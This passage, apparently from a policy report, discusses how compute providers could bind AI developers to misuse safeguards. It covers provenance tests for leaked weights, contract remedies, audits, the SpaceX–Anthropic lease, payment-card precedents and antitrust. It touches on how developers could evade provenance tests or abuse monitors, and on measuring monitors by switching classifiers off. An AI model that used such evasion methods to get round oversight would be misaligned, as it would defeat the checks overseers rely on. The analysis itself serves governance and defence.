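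The scan is affordable, since 100 machines could go through 2.9 million repositories in about 40 days at two minutes a model. The provider also needs a reference sample from the developer's secret model, and a developer that planned to break its promise could supply a false one. To prevent this, the sampling program could run on a machine that has loaded the weights for serving, and the chip could sign the result.

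False alarms matter because the provider would be accusing a customer of a serious breach. In July 2025, an anonymous group claimed that Huawei had derived its Pangu Pro model from Alibaba's Qwen. The group based its claim on a correlation of 0.927 between statistics of the two models' weights, where unrelated models usually score between 0.3 and 0.7. Huawei denied the claim, and the analysis disappeared from the internet. According to Bin Adil and Aamir, no neutral party could rerun the numbers. Their tool reports a match only at a probability of at least 90% and classes anything between 50% and 90% as unresolved. A provider that wanted to rely on such evidence would need to agree with the developer on the method, threshold and tester before any dispute.

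### Testing for family resemblance

When a search finds a suspect model, the provider needs to know whether it was derived from the developer's model. Testers can compare the two models' weights or, if they can only send requests to the suspect model, compare their answers.

Thakur and Khoury compare two models' weights to test whether the models are related. Most language models are stacks of blocks, each of which corrects the data passing through it. Training leaves a similar pattern in the blocks of every such model, so a simple comparison can make unrelated models look related. Thakur and Khoury subtract this pattern and compare what remains. Related models then score close to 1 and independently trained models close to 0.

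On 97 pairs of small models, every related pair scored higher than every unrelated pair, even though some of the descendants had been fine-tuned, compressed or stripped of part of their weights. The score also held up when a model was deliberately disguised by rearranging its internal numbers without changing its answers. Among ten public models built to the Llama 2 design, the method correctly identified the three descended from Llama 2. It works only if both models have the same number of layers and the same layer width, and it treats a distilled model as unrelated to the model it was distilled from.

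Perfect separation on a small sample doesn't establish a low error rate. Thakur and Khoury's method flags a suspect if it scores higher than every independently trained model in a comparison group. With *n* models in the group, the chance of wrongly flagging an unrelated suspect is at most

1 ÷ (*n* + 1).

With seven comparison models, the guarantee is only 1 in 8, or 12.5%. A 1% guarantee requires 99 independently trained models of the same shape, and there may be none for one of the largest commercial models.

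Models can also be related in several ways. *Who Built This Model?* (2026) separates models of independent origin from those in the same series and those built on a shared base, in tests on more than 110 pairs. The distinction would have mattered for Miqu, because thousands of legitimate models also descend from Llama 2. As *Witness Overlap* (2026) notes, evidence that two models are related doesn't show which came from the other. A developer could say that its own model and the suspect model descend from the same open model. That claim would be easier to check if the developer had given an auditor a dated sample of its weights before the suspect model appeared.

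*Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) describes a method that a tester can use when the suspect model is available only through an interface. The tester sends the suspect model and the original the same unfinished sentences and counts how often they continue with the same token. The tester then repeats this with a group of unrelated models to learn how much agreement to expect by coincidence.

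Suppose a suspect model agrees with the developer's model on 48% of 3,000 prompts and with the closest unrelated model on 35%. The random error in that 13-point gap is about 1.3 points, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. With 100 prompts, the random error would be about 7 points and the result would be doubtful. But a real gap could also arise because two developers trained on similar data, and more prompts won't rule that out.

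When Nikolić and colleagues ran their test on more than 600 models, 90–95% of the parents it named were correct, and it found 80–90% of the true relationships. With more prompts, it found more of the true relationships, but a larger share of the parents it named were wrong because it picked up weaker similarities with other causes. The choice of unrelated models also mattered. With only four picked at random from a varied collection, fewer than 10% of the parents it named were correct, but nearly all were when the testers already had a particular parent in mind, as a provider would.

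*Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (Qiu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that lists a model's likely ancestors and is designed to include all the true ones with a stated probability. With two true ancestors among 50 candidates and a target of 95%, the list included both in 96% of cases and had 2.1 names on average.

None of these models had more than 4 billion parameters, so the error rates may not hold for a leading commercial model. Nikolić and colleagues also assumed that nobody was trying to evade the test. A developer that had broken a contract would have good reason to try, for example by fine-tuning the model heavily before publishing it.

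### Private transfers

These methods all require a suspected copy of the model to examine. If a developer sells the weights to a partner that uses them only internally, there is no public file to scan and no interface to test. The provider would have to rely on an auditor finding unexplained income in the developer's accounts or an employee reporting the sale.

A developer can make its partners more careful by hiding a different mark in each partner's copy of the weights, which lets the developer trace a leaked copy to its source. *KinGuard* (2026) reports tests in which ordinary fine-tuning completely erased one earlier kind of mark, and merging the model with another quickly erased two kinds. The new kind that the paper proposes survived almost intact, but nobody has yet reported an independent attempt to remove it. Marks help a developer enforce its partners' promises, but they do little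 for a provider that doubts the developer, because the developer would leave them out of any copy it meant to hide.

### Substitutes for proof

A provider can't verify a promise about the future, but it may try to make a breach expensive through liquidated damages, a sum the parties fix in advance so that the provider doesn't have to prove its loss. Suppose a developer would owe $100 million for a release worth $30 million to it. The penalty should deter a public release, which the provider is certain to notice. But if the developer could sell the weights privately for the same $30 million with only a 10% chance of being caught, the expected penalty would be $10 million and the sale would still be profitable.

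If a contract sets damages for releasing the model's weights, the provider may have trouble collecting them. American courts generally enforce liquidated damages only if they are a reasonable estimate of the loss, and a release may cost the provider nothing, even if misuse of the model harms people who are not parties to the contract.

A compute provider can threaten to cut off future supply without going to court. A developer that needs tens of thousands of chips for its next model has a strong reason to keep its promises to its supplier. A supplier can also act on suspicion. The Indian Express' *Nvidia to buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion* (2026) reports that after SpaceX bought the parent company of Cursor, a coding company, OpenAI decided to withdraw its models from Cursor from November 2026, saying it couldn't be sure that SpaceX would keep to its contract. The threat is much weaker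 against a developer that is closing down or can buy from a competitor.

A developer can promise to give notice before releasing a model's weights, which is a smaller promise than never releasing them and one the provider can check. The contract might require the developer to tell the provider 60 days before publishing the weights of any model trained or served on the provider's machines, including derived models. If a model appears without that notice, the provider can prove the breach by checking the publication date against its record of notices. During the 60 days, outside testers could look for dangerous abilities, and the provider could object or decide not to renew the contract. A notice requirement doesn't stop a determined developer from releasing a model, but an honest developer has much less reason to refuse it than a permanent ban.

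### The case for open release

A ban on releasing weights also has drawbacks. In July 2026, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Mistral and others signed an open letter against broad restrictions on open-weight models. According to Business Standard's *Nvidia's $12.9 billion Hugging Face bet is about more than AI models*, the signatories argued that open weights let businesses, universities and public institutions use advanced AI without paying for the most expensive models. Open weights also encourage competition in models, chips and cloud services, and a company that runs a model on its own machines depends less on one supplier.

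Outside researchers also need open weights. The provenance tests described above exist because their inventors could download and examine hundreds of models. Researchers who can only send requests to a model can't study its weights, and the developer can change or withdraw the model while they are studying it.

A non-release condition would also increase the power of compute providers, a few of which already dominate their markets. Several providers sell their own models, so they would profit from a rule that stopped smaller developers from giving theirs away.

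These are good reasons not to ban every release, but they are weaker against a condition limited to specified dangerous capabilities. The letter's signatories accepted that developers lose some control over how people use a model once its weights are public, and asked for targeted safeguards instead of broad restrictions. A targeted condition might bar release only if a model helps substantially more with a specified harm, such as attacks on computer systems, than models that are already public. Testers would have to train away the model's refusals before measuring this, because anyone who downloads the weights can do the same.

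If a provider bars the release of weights only for models that fail a misuse test, both the developer and the provider have to trust the test. A model could pass in March and be released, and if someone finds a better way to draw out its abilities in June, the weights are already public. The condition should also lapse when comparable models become available elsewhere, since withholding one of many similar models protects nobody. A targeted condition therefore needs repeated expert judgement, while a complete ban needs only a check on whether the weights are public.

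### The lifted export control

For a time, a provider could have based a non-release condition partly on American law. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (January 2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule, added a control on exporting the weights of certain advanced closed-weight models. Mondaq's *Trump Administration Charts New Path On AI Export Controls* describes it as the first export control on model weights. According to Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025), cloud companies were supposed to ask certain customers whether they intended to export their models, and to apply for a licence if necessary.

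According to the law firm King & Spalding, the control excluded open-weight models and closed models trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. A developer might therefore have needed a licence to send its weights to one customer abroad, but not to publish them.

The Trump administration announced on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, that it would drop the Diffusion Rule. A November 2026 US rule formally ended the control on weights, according to Holland & Knight. A provider that wants a non-release commitment now has to get it by contract.

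### Nvidia and Hugging Face

In September 2026 Nvidia, the chip vendor with the most power to demand a promise not to release model weights, agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. In *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, Nvidia's chief executive, Huang (2026), promised that the site would continue to support open-weight models "from every model builder" and wouldn't require anyone to use Nvidia's chips. He added that Nvidia had released more than 500 models there.

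Nvidia has a commercial interest in open release because each company that downloads a model needs chips to run it on, and Nvidia sells most of them. It also provides computing power to developers because their models are open. Reporter.gr's *Nvidia* describes the Nemotron Coalition, through which Nvidia has said it will share data, expertise and computing resources with open-model makers including Mistral. A general ban on release in Nvidia's sales contracts would contradict both its commercial interest and its support for these developers, but a narrow condition about dangerous capabilities would still be consistent with the letter it signed.

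The purchase would also give Nvidia a means of detection that no other chip vendor has. The owner of Hugging Face can scan uploaded files before anyone else can download them, and can see which account sent them. If a developer had provided a sample of its weights, the site could hold any close match for review. That would prevent some leaks, perhaps including one like Miqu's, instead of only discovering them. But a determined uploader, or a developer that wanted to publish its own model, could use another website or a file-sharing network.

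Using Hugging Face to enforce chip contracts would be risky for Nvidia. If Nvidia removed a model because its developer had broken a chip contract, competitors could argue that it was using one business to control another, even if the model was dangerous. Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face still had to clear regulators when it was announced (Lilly, 2026, *It's Official*), and the Indian Express expected antitrust authorities in the United States and Europe to examine the deal. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, had turned down a $500 million investment from Nvidia the year before and has called concentration of power the biggest risk in AI.

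## Writing, auditing and enforcing the conditions

In May 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis with more than 220,000 Nvidia chips, from Elon Musk's SpaceX. SpaceX was a competitor because it had absorbed Musk's AI company xAI, which made the Grok models. Musk then wrote on X that SpaceX would supply AI companies that were taking the right steps to make their AI good for humanity, and that it reserved the right to reclaim the computing power if a customer's AI "engages in actions that harm humanity". His statement amounts to a very loose condition of service about misuse.

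### The SpaceX clause and the lease

It is unclear whether the contract contains this clause. *Elon Musk called Anthropic 'evil' 3 months ago* (Roytburg, 2026) noted that the press release didn't mention it. Musk said he had spent much of the previous week with senior Anthropic staff, learning how they kept Claude good for humanity, and was impressed. *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal* (Willison, 2026) presumed that Musk would decide what counted as harm, and called this a new kind of supply risk for Anthropic.

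The lease's ordinary exit terms are better documented. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares what the two companies told investors. In June, SpaceX said Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029 for about 325,000 chips at two sites. After the first three months, either side could leave on 90 days' notice. In late May, Musk had described the deal as a 180-day lease with 90 days' notice after that, according to a Reuters report in The Standard. He said SpaceX had asked for the short term and might need the machines back if computing power became very scarce.

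The companies later enlarged the deal. In its October share prospectus, Anthropic put its spending at up to $120.5 billion, with monthly payments of about $3.1 billion once SpaceX has delivered all the capacity, which Anthropic expected in December. Infobae's *Anthropic pagará hasta USD 120.500 millones a SpaceX por cómputo* (2026) reports that neither side can give notice until January 2027 under one agreement and March 2027 under the other. The notice period is 90 days, so SpaceX couldn't use this exit to take back any machines before April 2027.

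From 2027, SpaceX could use the ordinary exit to end the lease for any reason, including misuse or a better offer, without stating or proving it. A harm clause matters mainly before then, or when 90 days is too long to wait. It would also let SpaceX present a commercial decision as a safety decision, and Musk had already mentioned a commercial reason for wanting the machines back.

By contrast, Anthropic's contracts with Google, Amazon and Microsoft are mostly non-cancelable except for serious breaches that the party at fault fails to correct, according to Infobae, citing Data Center Dynamics. A provider can enforce a misuse safeguard under such a contract only if the contract requires the safeguard and treats failure to restore it as a serious breach.

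### A condition that someone can check

Musk's statement specifies an outcome but no control, evidence, judge or deadline, and the only remedy is to take back all the compute. The table compares it with a monitored-interface condition that a provider could check. The figures are illustrative.

| Part of the condition | Musk's statement | A checkable version |
|---|---|---|
| Duty | The AI must not harm humanity | Every outside request to a listed model on the rented machines passes through the abuse monitor |
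| Evidence | Not stated | Monthly totals of billed and monitored tokens, attestation reports, results of test requests |
| Who checks | Not stated | An auditor whom both sides accept |
| Time to repair | Not stated | 24 hours if the monitor is off, 30 days for a gap in the records |
| Remedy | Reclaim the computing power | Steps that become more severe if the breach continues |

The contract should define "listed model" to include fine-tuned versions, or the developer could escape the condition by retraining the model slightly. It should also set a tolerance, because two counts of the same tokens rarely agree exactly, even when both are made honestly. If the developer billed customers for 600 billion tokens and the monitor processed 597 billion, the difference is 0.5%, which the parties might accept as measurement error. A difference of 20% would start the period allowed for repairs.

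The remedies could follow in this order:

1. The provider sends a written notice and the developer submits a repair plan.
2. The provider stops delivering additional machines.
3. The provider blocks internet connections to the machines that serve the model.
4. The provider ends the contract, leaving time for the developer to move work that the breach doesn't affect.

Stopping further deliveries would have been a serious threat to Anthropic in autumn 2026, when SpaceX was still installing capacity, and it wouldn't have interrupted service for Anthropic's users. Blocking connections cuts off the developer's customers, who may include hospitals and banks that did nothing wrong. A rental provider also can't single out one model in an account, so the contract would have to keep the listed models on named machines.

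A provider should be able to respond to some breaches without a notice period, for example by blocking a transfer as soon as it sees a terabyte of data leaving for an unknown address. The contract could require the provider to give its reasons within two days and let an independent expert decide within ten whether the block was justified. A provider that acted without good grounds would refund the fees for the interruption, which would discourage providers from using a safety clause to recover machines they wanted for themselves.

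An outcome clause like Musk's has the advantage of covering dangers that its drafters didn't foresee. With only a list of controls, a developer could follow every item while its model helped with an attack that nobody expected. A contract could therefore include a general clause about severe harm as a backup to the list, with an independent expert deciding whether the harm had occurred and whether the developer's model had contributed to it.

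### When to ask

A provider has the most influence over a developer before it gives them access to the machines, but most misuse safeguards don't exist yet. The table lists what a provider could ask for at each stage.

| Stage | What the provider can require | What it can withhold |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | Identity and ownership checks, a security audit, a list of sites, a promise to give notice before releasing weights | The machines |
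| During training | Limits on outbound traffic, samples of staff access logs, an explanation if computing use doesn't match the declared work | The next delivery of machines |
| Before serving | A tested abuse monitor, attestation of the serving software, an audit of how the developer vets users | The serving machines' internet connection |
| While serving and afterwards | Comparison of invoices with monitoring logs, reports of serious jailbreaks, notice before release | More capacity, or renewal |

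Before training, the provider can require only a plan for the monitor, because the developer doesn't yet know what the model will be able to do. The contract could base the strictness of the monitor on tests of the finished model. A model that gives no more help with hacking than existing models might need only routine monitoring, while a more capable one would need cyber classifiers and vetted access.

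A chip vendor that sells its products outright has to settle everything at the first stage, unless the buyer expects to order more. A landlord or cloud company gets another chance whenever a customer expands. Anthropic and SpaceX signed and amended their agreements several times between May and October, and SpaceX could have asked for new evidence each time.

### What an independent audit adds

Besides interviewing staff and testing controls, an auditor can examine confidential material that a developer would not show to a competing compute provider. Brundage and colleagues cite a practice from company mergers, in which a "clean team" reads the sensitive documents and stays out of decisions where the information would create a conflict of interest. A compute provider could similarly receive the auditor's conclusions without seeing the developer's safeguards in detail.

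Auditors can also make misleading claims without reporting anything false. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error, in which an auditor examines one part of a company correctly and draws the wrong conclusion about the whole. They describe four ways it can happen:

- The auditor examines the best-known product and misses a riskier one, such as a custom model running in a customer's own data centre.
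- The company changes a filter or a tool after the audit, so the findings no longer describe the system in use.
- Each part is safe when tested alone, but the parts are dangerous in combination.
- The public interface is well protected, but the stored weights behind it are not.

To keep a condition of service effective, the auditor's instructions should list every version of the model and every site where it runs, and specify which changes require a new check.

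Brundage and colleagues' four levels of assurance differ in what the auditor may see and how long the work takes. The table compares the lower two with existing security assessments. At the third level, auditors would have access to all the company's models and records over several years. At the fourth, several independent teams would look for deliberate deception, using unannounced inspections.

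| Assessment | What it covers | What it can tell a provider about misuse safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 Type 2 report | Controls the company describes, over a stated period | Little, unless the company included them |
| ISO 27001 certificate | The company's process for managing security risks | Very little |
| Cloud Security Alliance's AI controls | A standard list of controls for AI services | Whether listed controls exist, but not how many attacks they stop |
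| Level 1 frontier audit | One AI system, over a few weeks to a few months | Basic failures, and dangerous abilities that standard tests expose |
| Level 2 frontier audit | Several systems and company practices, over months | Carelessness, selective use of test results, and gaps between policy and practice |

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, published its AI Controls Matrix in 2025 and has since added guidelines for auditors. The matrix divides responsibility for the controls among the cloud company, the model's developer and the firms that build products on the model. This division suits a condition of service because the parties can see which controls the developer has to prove. But a checklist works best for familiar risks, and an auditor can confirm that an abuse monitor is in place without testing whether it can be bypassed.

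Auditors in the level 1 frontier audit that Brundage and colleagues describe can separate the monitor's refusals from the model's own, which outside test requests can't do. They can send the same requests with the safety classifiers on and off and compare the results. Suppose the model alone refuses 700 of 1,000 dangerous requests, and the model and monitor together stop 960. The monitor then stops 260 of the 300 requests the model would have answered, or about 87%.

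A level 2 auditor also checks that the model under examination is the one the developer has deployed. But Brundage and colleagues assume that the developer isn't actively deceiving the auditor at this level, and they say the audit can't detect hidden systems. A compute provider could help by giving the auditor its chip-use records to compare with the developer's account of its systems. When a developer refuses access without adequate justification, Brundage and colleagues think the auditor should count the refusal against it, as auditors do in other fields.

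They also found that outside assessments of AI rarely examined safeguards at the level of the whole platform rather than the model. A provider will therefore seldom find answers to its questions about monitoring and account checks in an existing assessment. They count a review of an Anthropic risk report by the research group METR among the first level 1 audits, but it concerned sabotage by the model, not misuse by customers.

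The largest developers can afford audits. Brundage and colleagues very roughly estimate $300,000 to $600,000 for a level 1 audit, $1 million or more for level 2, and several million dollars a year for the higher levels. Anthropic's full payments to SpaceX would be $3.1 billion a month, or $1 million about every 14 minutes. A start-up that rents 50 chips could hardly afford an audit, so a provider would need either a cheaper check for small customers or a threshold below which it relied on a warranty.

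The auditor's independence is harder to secure. Enron and Wirecard, two companies whose accounts proved fraudulent, are Brundage and colleagues' examples of what can happen when auditors earn most of their income from a few large clients. They want payment to come from someone other than the audited company at the higher levels. If the provider paid, an auditor would depend on a company that may want its competitor to fail. Providers could instead pay a small levy into a fund that appoints auditors. A tenth of a cent per chip-hour on 325,000 chips would raise

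325,000 × 8,760 hours × $0.001 ≈ $2.8 million a year,

which is close to Brundage and colleagues' estimate for a higher-level audit.

### State laws and the White House accord

American law gives providers only limited help with audits. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework that covers their use of outside assessors. When they release a new model, they must also report to what extent outside evaluators helped assess its risks. The law doesn't require developers to hire any, so a developer can comply by reporting that it used none. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also relies mainly on published frameworks and incident reports.

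Brundage and colleagues compared the risks these laws cover with their own list and found that the two state laws cover information security fully but intentional misuse only partly, while the European code of practice covers both fully. A provider that required only compliance with state law would therefore get better coverage of theft than of misuse.

In September 2026, President Trump and six companies, including Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Nvidia, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press and Forbes, it calls for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and not enforceable in court. A compute provider could make part of it enforceable through a contract that requires an external auditor and specifies what the auditor must examine. Without that specification, a company could keep its promise by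 hiring a firm to examine something unrelated to misuse.

### The payment-card precedent

Card companies have imposed security conditions through private contracts for two decades. Visa, Mastercard and other card networks agreed on the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard in 2004 and founded a council in 2006 to maintain it. The networks require the banks that process card payments to hold shops to the standard. A large shop must have an assessment every year, while a small one usually completes a questionnaire. If a shop does not comply, the network can fine its bank, which passes the fine on to the shop.

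The same chain could run from a chip vendor through a cloud company to a developer, with each company contracting only with the next. In this way, a supplier can regulate businesses with which it has no contract.

Compliance has been patchy. Verizon, which assesses companies against the standard, reported that 52.5% of the organisations it examined were fully compliant in 2017, 27.9% in 2019 and 43.4% in 2020. These were organisations that had agreed to an assessment, so the figures may not represent all shops. A company counts as non-compliant if it misses any part of the standard, which has 12 main requirements. If a company had a 90% chance of meeting each one, independently of the others, its chance of meeting all 12 would be

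0.9¹² ≈ 28%.

The rate of full compliance can therefore be low even when performance on each requirement is fairly good. An AI contract with a dozen controls would produce similar results, and a provider that terminated customers for any lapse would soon lose most of them. This is another reason for remedies that start with fixing the lapse.

The standard's best-known weakness is that a certificate only shows compliance at the time of the assessment. The American retailer Target passed its assessment in September 2013, and within weeks attackers began stealing about 40 million of its customers' card numbers. Card networks have often concluded after a breach that the victim wasn't compliant when it happened. That may be true, but it doesn't help anyone who had relied on the certificate. Abuse monitors change faster than shop tills, so an annual assessment would be even less reliable for them.

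Banks and card networks also have a financial reason to enforce the standard, since they bear much of the cost of card fraud. When someone uses an AI model to attack a hospital, the harm falls on the hospital and its patients, and the compute provider still receives its rent. Providers would therefore need some other reason to enforce a misuse condition, such as legal liability, insurance terms or the risk to their reputation.

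### Whether a provider would enforce its own condition

Anthropic relies on SpaceX for computing power and supplies a large share of its revenue. SpaceX's report for the third quarter of 2026 attributed 34.5% of its $14.6 billion revenue to one unnamed customer, whom Bloomberg identified as Anthropic, according to Cape Fear Advisors. *SpaceX-Aktie vor Mega-Rally* reports that the analyst Kutgun Maral calculated that Anthropic's full payments would make up 25–28% of SpaceX's forecast revenue for early 2027. A provider that would lose a quarter of its revenue by cutting off a customer over a failed filter has a strong financial reason to delay.

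SpaceX told the US securities regulator in June that losing Anthropic wouldn't be so serious, because computing power was scarce and it could easily find other customers for the capacity or use it for its own models. SpaceX had a reason to say this, because it was arguing that its business didn't depend substantially on the agreements and that it therefore didn't have to file them. If finding new customers at the same price took two months, SpaceX would lose about $6.2 billion at the full rate. If new customers were already waiting, the threat to cut off Anthropic would be believable, but SpaceX would also have less reason to tolerate any dispute with its competitor.

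The larger cloud companies' interests are even more complicated. Anthropic's prospectus describes Amazon, Google and Microsoft as its investors, competitors and customers as well as its suppliers. A cloud company that publicly found Anthropic had broken a safety condition would lose money as an investor, might gain as a competitor, and would put a very large contract at risk as a supplier. According to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Anthropic has agreed to spend $111 billion with Google, $110 billion with Amazon and $31 billion with Microsoft, however much of the capacity it uses. Outsiders couldn't easily tell which interest had led a provider to enforce a condition or overlook a breach.

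A developer can weaken the threat by using several suppliers. UA.News' *Anthropic commits up to $567 billion for computing capacity* reports that Anthropic has built software that distributes its work among Amazon's, Google's, Nvidia's and AMD's chips, partly to depend less on any one of these companies. Under a strategy called Anthropic Direct, it has also begun to lease capacity in data centres that partners build and operate for it. If Anthropic controls the machines there, no cloud company will be able to impose a condition on that work, but the chip vendor, the landlord and the project's financiers still could. UA.News lists potential financing of $42 billion from Broadcom, $20 billion from Google and $15 billion from Amazon.

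Developers can't easily switch providers, though. Anthropic told investors that failing to secure enough computing power was a significant risk to training and offering its models. A developer that lost 325,000 chips couldn't replace them in a week. Andrew Moore, a former head of Google's cloud AI business, told Roytburg that Anthropic would have contingency plans for three, six and twelve months ahead. A provider's threat is therefore strongest when it can act quickly, because a long notice period gives the developer time to leave instead of repairing the safeguard.

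A small developer is in a weaker position. A provider loses almost no revenue by closing an account with 50 chips, so it might enforce a condition strictly against start-ups but keep negotiating with its largest customer. The largest customers also tend to have the most capable models. To detect unequal treatment, an auditor could compare how long customers of different sizes took to fix similar breaches and what action the provider took in the meantime.

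Providers could reduce these conflicts between safety rules and sales targets by giving up some of their discretion. An independent expert could decide whether a breach had occurred, and the contract could make the first enforcement steps automatic. For example, if the token counts still differed by 20% after 30 days, deliveries would stop unless the expert granted an extension. A provider could still agree to waive the clause, so the contract might also require it to tell the auditor if it did.

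### Nvidia's demands on cloud companies

Nvidia's reported demands in 2026 show how much a chip vendor can ask of its customers when supply is short. It reportedly asked to approve the tenants of cloud companies in its partnership programme. Those companies had reason to consider the request, because Nvidia's revenue guarantee made lenders more willing to finance their data centres. Nvidia's finance chief said the company was paid twice, through the chip sale and through a share of the rent.

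An investor that guarantees revenue has a legitimate interest in whether the tenants can pay. But if it approves each tenant, it can also decide which AI companies get computing power, and here the guarantor is Nvidia, the largest supplier of the chips those companies need. That helps explain the partners' resistance and the reported antitrust worries inside Nvidia. According to the Wall Street Journal, Nvidia put some of the deals on hold. Nvidia told Tom's Hardware that the programme was still in place and "continues to evolve".

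In early November, the Financial Times reported that Nvidia had made a second demand, telling cloud companies worldwide that at least 51% of their business must come from customers outside China. The condition applied to new contracts and had begun during the summer, according to TechRadar's *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*. Nvidia's sales staff had passed it on by word of mouth, and Reuters couldn't immediately verify the report, according to The Standard's *Nvidia orders data centre clients to reduce China exposure, FT reports*. Nvidia said in its statement that American policy encouraged cloud companies to win business wherever they could.

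An unwritten condition is hard to check because nobody can be sure what it measures. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tells data center operators to limit business from Chinese customers* described the limit as a share of services, TechRadar described it as a share of revenue, and CNBC reported a limit on the share of chips rented to Chinese companies. Take a cloud company with 10,000 chips that rents 4,500 new ones to Chinese customers at $3 an hour and 5,500 older ones to everyone else at $1.50. Chinese customers use 45% of its chips but provide

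(4,500 × 3) ÷ (4,500 × 3 + 5,500 × 1.5) ≈ 62%

of its revenue. The company would satisfy the limit on one reading and break it on another, and each side could honestly believe it was right.

In November, the US government restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips but still allowed some business with them below a threshold. Singh's *Nvidia chip sellers warn neoclouds against serving Chinese firms* cites a CNBC report that companies selling Nvidia's chips then told cloud companies to stop serving Chinese firms altogether if they wanted more chips. The sellers apparently preferred losing customers to risking a violation, and some looked for other buyers for chips meant for data centres that would have served Chinese firms.

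These demands concerned a customer's nationality, which a cloud company can check far more easily than it can check an abuse monitor. They spread quickly because Nvidia's chips were scarce and government penalties were a serious threat. A seller would have the same influence over cloud companies if it required misuse safeguards, but less reason to insist without a law behind the requirement. The sellers' caution suggests that vague legal threats could lead providers to refuse whole groups of customers instead of examining their safeguards.

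### Agreed minimum terms and competition law

A provider that imposes misuse conditions may lose customers to one that doesn't. If the major providers all required the same minimum safeguards, a developer would gain little by switching, and each provider could enforce the terms with less fear of losing business. Common terms would also reduce the developer's costs, because one audit could satisfy several suppliers. Anthropic, for example, would otherwise have to prove the same controls separately to at least four suppliers. Small cloud companies, which can't afford to write their own standards, could adopt the common one.

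The objection is that competitors would be agreeing on whom to refuse, and the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade in the United States. European law has a similar rule. A good purpose isn't enough to excuse such an agreement. In 1978, the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected public safety. It held that courts should judge a restriction by its effect on competition, not by whether competition is good for the public. An agreement among cloud companies to boycott any developer without an abuse monitor could face the same difficulty, even if the monitor prevented serious harm.

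Technical standards have a better chance if nobody manipulates them. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel electrical conduit packed a standards meeting with new members to vote down a plastic alternative, and the Supreme Court held that they weren't immune from an antitrust claim. Compute providers that sell their own AI models might face a similar accusation if their common terms excluded open-weight developers or demanded controls that only the largest companies could afford.

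Providers could lower the antitrust risk by limiting what they agree on. A standards body that included developers, independent researchers and customers could define the controls and the evidence. Each provider would then decide alone whether to require them and how to respond to a breach. The providers wouldn't need to share prices or customer lists. Developers could appeal to someone outside the industry, and the body would have to accept any method that gave equivalent protection. Before starting, the companies could ask the US Justice Department whether it would be likely to challenge the arrangement.

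These precautions would also weaken the terms. If each provider may decide whether to enforce the standard, one that needs revenue can ignore it, and developers who want to avoid the standard will move there. Binding every provider would require a law, or a government decision to exempt the agreement from competition rules. Common terms can still make audits cheaper and breaches easier to compare, and they would make it harder for a dominant supplier such as Nvidia to present its own conditions as safety measures.
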